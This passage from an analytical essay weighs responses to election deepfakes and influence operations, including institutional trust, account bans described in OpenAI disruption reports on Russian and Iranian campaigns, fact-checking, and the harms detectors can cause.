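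Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from genuine recordings, but argues for improving institutional "backstops" rather than digital ones. A backstop is what people rely on when they cannot tell from a recording whether it is true. For the polling announcement, it could be an election authority that answers the phone and a local newspaper that checks with it.

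This view has some historical support. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses centuries of fakery and earlier changes in recording technology. According to Paris and Donovan's report on cheap fakes, when judges began to allow photographs as evidence in the 1850s, people distrusted the photographs and preferred witnesses and written records. Similarly, Simon and Altay argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a high-quality one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

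An institution can do this only if people trust it. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to people who distrust the certifier, and that the institutions people rely on for knowledge are eroding. Wilde's proposal therefore has the same weakness as a provenance record or a fact-check. Rebuilding trust in a newspaper or an election office also takes years, much longer than the weeks a platform needs to install a detector.

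WITNESS objects to judging the threat by election results. It says the relief after the 2024 elections "misses the point" because journalists and human rights defenders still faced serious threats, especially outside rich countries. For example, if the Sudanese walkie-talkie recording was genuine, election results would not reflect the harm of being unable to verify it.

The objection is sound, but it does not show how common such harm is. WITNESS supports it with cases from its own work and warns of a collapse of public trust, but gives no measurements of one. Simon and Altay found little evidence that people widely doubt all information, though they cite a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find every type of media less credible, even after they learned that the videos were fake.

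The two sides partly agree about the harms. Simon and Altay also complain that the focus on elections draws attention away from other harms, including fake nudes that may keep women out of politics and AI-assisted harassment of minorities. They differ from WITNESS mainly on what to do. WITNESS wants better detection tools for the people most at risk, while Simon and Altay put more weight on the conduct of politicians and the fairness of elections. Neither side provides evidence that detection tools have reduced the harms they describe.

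### Closing accounts

Investigators can sometimes learn more from the accounts that spread a fake than from the file itself. WITNESS describes an image of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, which pro-Russian accounts used to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. Detection tools gave conflicting results about whether AI had altered it. Analysts resolved the case partly by tracking related accounts and finding images in a similar style.

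Platforms can also close accounts without deciding how each file was made. An expert told Canadian legislators that an influence operation has a long "kill chain", a series of steps at which defenders can stop it (testimony on openparliament.ca). Before a deepfake can go viral, its distributors need fake accounts that get past the platform's checks. Much of the defence therefore consists of older methods, such as examining internet addresses, that have little to do with AI.

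AI companies can also close accounts. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned, the Russian "Dark Clark" and the Iranian "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

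But AI-made fakes were only a small part of the operators' work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to Bandera's supporters.

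A deepfake detector could have done almost nothing about the school event, because the event was real and the deception was about who had requested it. Much of the fake centre's research was also original work by its staff.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to generate social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that the campaigns placing stories in established media reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

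OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a similar, earlier case involving a supposed institute that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A detector for AI-generated text would not be expected to flag the copies, even though some carried the wrong author's name.

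Account bans also have limits. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operators had more than a year to publish before OpenAI reported them. The bans did not remove the articles. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, took down its author pages, but posts by a fake persona on the American site Daily Kos were still online when NPR reported on the campaign. Both groups had used VPNs, which hide a user's location, so they may be able to open new accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use several AI models, so a ban by one company may only slow it down.

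OpenAI has not shown that the bans reduced harm. It rated the August campaign at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread across platforms and to real audiences. This rating means the campaign was on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. That is more informative than a count of closed accounts, but it doesn't show whether people believed what they saw. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in showing that it polices its products. The operators' own reports are unreliable too, because the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

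The same uncertainty applies to influence operations in general. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether those campaigns change public opinion.

### Measures that also cover cheap fakes

A measure that works only on AI-generated media does not affect most election misinformation. In the News Literacy Project's American collection, about 6% of examples involved AI, and the most common tactic was to take an image or quotation out of context. Even a perfect AI detector could have identified only that 6%, so a fact-checking programme that dealt with 10% of all the examples would have covered more. This comparison counts every example equally, though one convincing deepfake could do more harm than many crude posts.

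The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* describes a viral video from the 2020 American election that supposedly showed Joe Biden wearing a hidden wire during a debate. The "wire" was a crease in his shirt. The article recommends that AI countermeasures focus on popular fakes rather than technically perfect ones. A platform that followed this advice would prioritize checking the posts that were spreading fastest, and would look for false claims as well as AI-generated content.

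The evidence for fact-checks is better than for most other measures, but they do not correct every kind of harm. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. A correction should therefore help more with the polling announcement, where the false belief itself keeps people at home, than with a fake scandal that has already damaged a politician's reputation. The correction still has to reach the people who saw the fake before the polls close.

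Election authorities can also publish accurate information before any fake appears. Voters who already know where their polling station is, and where to confirm that it is open, have some protection against a deepfake, a forged letter or a rumour. Simon and Altay suggest that AI companies give standard answers to basic questions such as when election day is. Neither measure requires anyone to determine how a video was made, but both are of little use against a fake confession or a fabricated war scene.

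Prevention of this kind is as hard to evaluate as a detector, because a voter who ignores the fake announcement after reading a leaflet from the election office leaves no more trace than one who never saw the announcement. But an election authority could test its leaflets fairly easily by sending them to randomly chosen households and asking people afterwards what they knew.

### Harm that moves to other people

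A defence can reduce the harm from deepfakes and still leave some people worse off. Paris, who published a report on cheap fakes with Donovan in 2019, says in Schiffer (2019), *AI can't protect us from deepfakes, argues new report*, that technical fixes "make things better for some but could make things worse for others". She feared that companies would use the need for new detection models to justify collecting huge numbers of images of people's lives. She and Donovan also warned in their report that relying on AI could concentrate more data and power in private companies.

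Robert Chesney, a legal scholar who had warned about deepfakes with Citron that year, was not persuaded. He accepted that unregulated private companies might gain access to more information, but did not think this was bad in itself. He and Paris agreed that some technical response was necessary and had to work alongside the law.

Later evidence supports Paris's general warning better than her specific example of face collections. Like Paris, anlen and Wojciak are concerned about these collections, but they don't measure the harm. There is more evidence that detectors harm people by flagging their genuine recordings as fake. Provenance records could put people with older phones at a similar disadvantage.

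The harm that countermeasures cause is easy to miss because it falls on different people from those they protect. A platform that reports how many deepfakes it removed may have helped voters in one country while labelling an activist's genuine video as AI-generated in another. It could start to measure such errors by having people check a random sample of flagged videos and publishing the share that were genuine for each language and region.
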